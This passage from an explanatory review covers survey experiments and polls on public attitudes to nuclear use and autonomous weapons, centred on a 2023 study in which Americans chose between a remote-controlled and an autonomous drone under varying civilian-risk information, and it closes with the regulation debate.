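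In *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading*, Herzog (2026) defended the research and, as the title suggests, accused its critic of reading it selectively. Herzog discussed the study's design and how public debate can affect nuclear restraint, and argued for keeping analysis separate from advocacy. Herzog also argued that public opinion can both enable and constrain nuclear use. For a disarmament campaign, the findings are therefore a warning about public support for nuclear strikes, but also a reason to try to change it.

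Experts and politicians can also influence the public. In *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025), which appeared in a March 2026 journal issue, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf examine this influence on views of arms control. They argue that new technology and rivalry among several great powers have made the subject so complex that most people know little about it, so they rely on rules of thumb, and "elite cues", meaning signals from experts and politicians, can easily sway them. In the lab's earlier survey of 5,002 people in five NATO countries, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024), respondents in every country also said they knew little about nuclear arms control. If leaders can shape opinion this easily, public support for a policy may partly reflect what those leaders have already told the public.

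## What did the experiments on autonomous weapons find?

Smetana studied autonomous weapons alongside his nuclear experiments. The conference paper *Autonomous Weapons and Moral Judgements* (2019) reported a survey experiment on Americans two years before his first nuclear experiments appeared in print. Three journal articles followed in 2022, 2023 and 2026, all with Rosendorf as first author, Smetana second and Vranka third.

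### Approval and blame

The conference paper became Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022). American participants read about a military strike that killed civilians, in versions that differed in how much the weapon did by itself. The more autonomous the weapon, the less participants approved of the strike and the less ethical they thought it. But the degree of autonomy did not change how much they blamed the commanders and operators for the deaths.

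In a common argument against these weapons, some philosophers warn of a "responsibility gap". They say it would be unfair to blame commanders for something they could neither control nor foresee, and a machine is not a moral agent, so perhaps nobody is responsible for the deaths. The participants held the humans responsible anyway. This doesn't refute the philosophers, because the public can blame someone unfairly, or blame someone whom no court could convict.

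### The choice between two drones

In *Algorithmic Aversion*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) next examined what might make people accept an autonomous weapon. They tested three possible sources of people's aversion to these weapons: fear of mistakes, a lack of accountability, and the belief that death by machine violates human dignity.

A June 2022 experiment had 999 American adults read about a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a suspected training camp in a village, and the commander had to choose between a remote-controlled drone, for which a human pilot would select the target, and an autonomous drone, for which a computer program would. All respondents read that a strike from afar would keep UN troops safe but might hit civilians mistaken for fighters.

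The researchers randomly assigned respondents to five groups. The control group learned nothing more. The other four read about the risk of misidentification with each drone, based on data from previous operations. One of these groups also read that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. The researchers kept the risks fairly low to make the strike seem plausible, and based them partly on data suggesting that about one in eight people killed by American drones was a civilian.

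Respondents then said which drone they preferred. They could answer "neither", but the survey then made them pick one. The article reports odds ratios, which together with the group sizes give the number of people behind each result:

| Stated risk of misidentification | Respondents | Chose the autonomous drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None stated (control group) | 216 | 16 (7%) |
| Equal for both drones | 202 | 28 (14%) |
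| Equal, with accountable officers | 189 | 31 (16%) |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | 188 | 117 (62%) |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 204 | 137 (67%) |

An odds ratio is how many times larger the odds of an answer are in one group than in another, and 1 means no difference. When the two drones were equally risky, 28 people chose the autonomous drone and 174 did not, so the odds were 0.16. When the remote-controlled drone was somewhat riskier, the odds were 117 to 71, or 1.65, giving an odds ratio of 10.24. The share of people choosing the autonomous drone rose less, from 14 to 62 percent, which is about four and a half times as high.

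Reading that the risks were equal doubled the odds compared with the control group (odds ratio 2.01, p = 0.034). Some people had apparently assumed that the autonomous drone was more dangerous. This result is fragile because it rests on 28 people against 16. It does not hold if the researchers exclude respondents who wrongly answered a check question about the stated risk, or if they weight the sample to match the American population. The sample needed some correction because 63 percent of respondents had a degree, compared with 48 percent in census figures.

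The jump to 62 percent is much larger and holds up in robustness checks. Making the remote-controlled drone much riskier added only five more percentage points. That increase was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.24, p = 0.308), but with groups of this size, a real rise of ten points could easily go undetected.

Fear of mistakes cannot explain all of the aversion. If people cared only about mistakes, the equal-risk group should have split roughly in half, but 86 percent of it chose the human pilot. Comparing the groups suggests that about half of respondents had only a weak preference for the pilot and would switch if the pilot were somewhat more likely to hit civilians. Another third chose the pilot even when that risk was much higher. Some of them may reject killing by machine on principle, and others may not have believed the figures.

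### Why did people prefer the human pilot?

Respondents also explained their choice in their own words. Most of those in the control group who preferred the pilot mentioned mistakes, for example by saying that a person could tell civilians from insurgents better than a program.

A separate survey of 300 Americans supports this. They read the control group's scenario and estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the remote-controlled one. Those who rated the autonomous drone more favorably on this risk were more likely to choose it. If the odds ratio of 1.036 is per percentage point of estimated risk, a 20-point difference roughly doubles the odds.

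The article seems to misdescribe this measure as the autonomous drone's risk minus the remote-controlled drone's. An odds ratio above 1 would then mean that people preferred the drone they thought more dangerous. The authors probably subtracted in the opposite order, since their test of the same two estimates has a negative sign.

Reading about accountable officers had no significant effect on people's choice (odds ratio 1.22, p = 0.484), and a larger survey of 1,037 people found the same. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group raised accountability themselves, though one sentence about officers may also be too little to reassure anyone. In the larger survey, 57 percent said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than others to choose it.

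The evidence on dignity is weak. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the 999 respondents answered a follow-up survey. The researchers scored their concern for human dignity by averaging their agreement with three statements:

- even terrorists should be treated with dignity;
- only humans should be allowed to kill other humans;
- an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously.

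People with higher scores were more likely to prefer the pilot. However, the association disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample, and it was not significant in the two groups told that the remote-controlled drone was riskier. Some association is also to be expected, because the second statement nearly restates the objection to autonomous weapons.

In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by the two drones, but 41 percent thought killing by a computer program was less ethical. Nobody in the main experiment used the word "dignity" when explaining their choice. One person who objected on principle wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

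Respondents in the same survey compared the drones in eight respects. Their answers on three of these predicted which drone they chose: the risk of misidentification, the chance of completing the mission, and whether killing by a program was more or less ethical. That analysis covered only about 160 people, so it could have missed smaller effects of cost or accountability.

### Do people in other countries react the same way?

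The 2023 study surveyed only Americans, and its targets were insurgents whom many readers would consider terrorists, which may have made respondents more willing to approve of any weapon. *Mind over Metal*, a 2026 article by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, including the German arms control researcher Anja Dahlmann, addressed both limits. Its experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China varied the information about the risk of misidentification and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

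The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* found that respondents in all four countries reacted similarly to the information about risk. The enemy's identity had no significant effect, so the earlier American result probably did not depend on the choice of Boko Haram as the enemy. Support for autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three countries.

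The four countries differ greatly in politics and military power, so a shared reaction to risk is more convincing than another American survey would be. But people can react similarly to new information and still hold different opinions. Chinese and German respondents, for example, could both become more supportive of a weapon after reading that it makes fewer mistakes, yet still differ widely in how much they support it.

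### Is public opposition firm?

Opinion polls give a different impression. In a December 2020 survey of 28 countries, 62 percent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 21 percent supported them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned the poll from the research company Ipsos. Opposition had been 56 percent in January 2017 and 61 percent in late 2018, though the polls did not all cover the same countries.

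Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) gives figures for the four countries that Rosendorf and his colleagues later studied. Opposition to autonomous weapons was 72 percent in Germany, 60 percent in China, 52 percent in the United States and 46 percent in Brazil. Support was higher in Brazil (36 percent) than in China (32 percent), unlike in the 2026 experiment. The wording and the date may explain the difference, and Ipsos warns that its Brazilian and Chinese samples are more affluent and connected than the population as a whole.

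The results of the polls and the drone experiment are compatible because they measure different things. Ipsos asked people how they felt about using autonomous weapons in war at all. Participants in the 2023 experiment had to choose which of two drones should carry out a strike, even if they opposed both. Someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons could pick the autonomous drone because it would kill fewer civilians, so the 62 percent who chose it cannot all be counted as supporters of the technology.

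The reasons people gave are harder to reconcile. Among Americans who opposed the weapons in the Ipsos poll, 70 percent agreed that machines should not be allowed to kill, and only 19 percent chose technical failures. In the drone experiment, mistakes were the main concern. Ipsos gave people a list of reasons, and it is easy to select a moral principle from a list. Participants in the drone experiment answered in their own words, but only after reading a text about the danger of misidentifying civilians.

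Researchers were already arguing about this kind of influence in 2016. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania had found in an experiment that opposition to autonomous weapons weakened when they were militarily more useful than the alternatives. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist whose own survey had found about 55 percent of Americans opposed, criticized the experiment in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She argued that such scenarios prime people to answer in a certain way, and that unprompted answers are a better guide to public opinion. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that simple polls mix views on autonomy with views on weapons in general, so context matters.

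Carpenter's objection is stronger if the question is what people believe now, but Horowitz's approach is better for predicting how they would react to new facts. Smetana and his co-authors set out to test such reactions. Because the scenario could prime respondents, they ended their survey with a short debriefing meant to counteract any effect it had.

Later work by Horowitz complicates the idea that moral objections are fixed and practical ones flexible. *Morally opposed* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) found that moral conviction about autonomous weapons was widespread, but that people opposed them for different reasons. It distinguishes the strength of a moral conviction from its subject, which may be the nature of the weapon or its results. Someone who believes that machines must never kill has little reason to change their mind when accuracy improves, while someone equally convinced that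 armies must spare civilians might come to demand the more accurate machine. The surveys are several years old, since a working paper by Horowitz and Maxey described them in February 2020.

The newest comparison suggests that opposition may be milder than the Ipsos polls imply. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, Germany and China, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That system received the lowest average rating in every country, but its rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89.

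This rating probably understates the opposition to an autonomous drone strike on a village, because the survey described a defence system attacking enemy units on a battlefield and did not mention civilians. The researchers expect an offensive weapon to meet more opposition on principle. Even for the defensive system, people who rejected killing by machine on principle gave lower ratings, although belief in the general benefits of AI predicted ratings much more strongly. Support for military AI was also relatively high in China, which is consistent with the four-country experiment.

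Together, these studies suggest that opposition to autonomous weapons is only partly elastic. Many people dislike the weapons but would accept them if they clearly spared civilians, while a substantial minority would still reject them.

### What do the authors think about regulation?

Campaigners for a ban cite polls partly because the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and some lawyers read it as forbidding weapons that the public finds abhorrent. A poll is weak grounds for a permanent ban if opinion can shift this far when people read about a difference in risk.

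Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka draw a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Aversion*. They warn that restrictions may not last, and predict that the public will support autonomous weapons if these prove better than human-operated ones at telling civilians from fighters. Their experiment cannot establish this, because respondents read the risk figures as facts, whereas in a real war an army would publish its own figures and others would dispute them. A third of respondents also refused the autonomous drone even when it was much safer for civilians.

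The three authors still see value in regulation, because the technology may never become that accurate and part of the aversion does not depend on accuracy. They advise campaigners to combine the argument about accidents with the moral one, since a better machine would undermine only the first. Few of their respondents thought in terms of dignity, so the simpler claim that a human should make the decision to kill would probably persuade more people than an appeal to dignity.

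Campaigners will have time to try this, because nations agreed at the end of UN talks in Geneva in November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).
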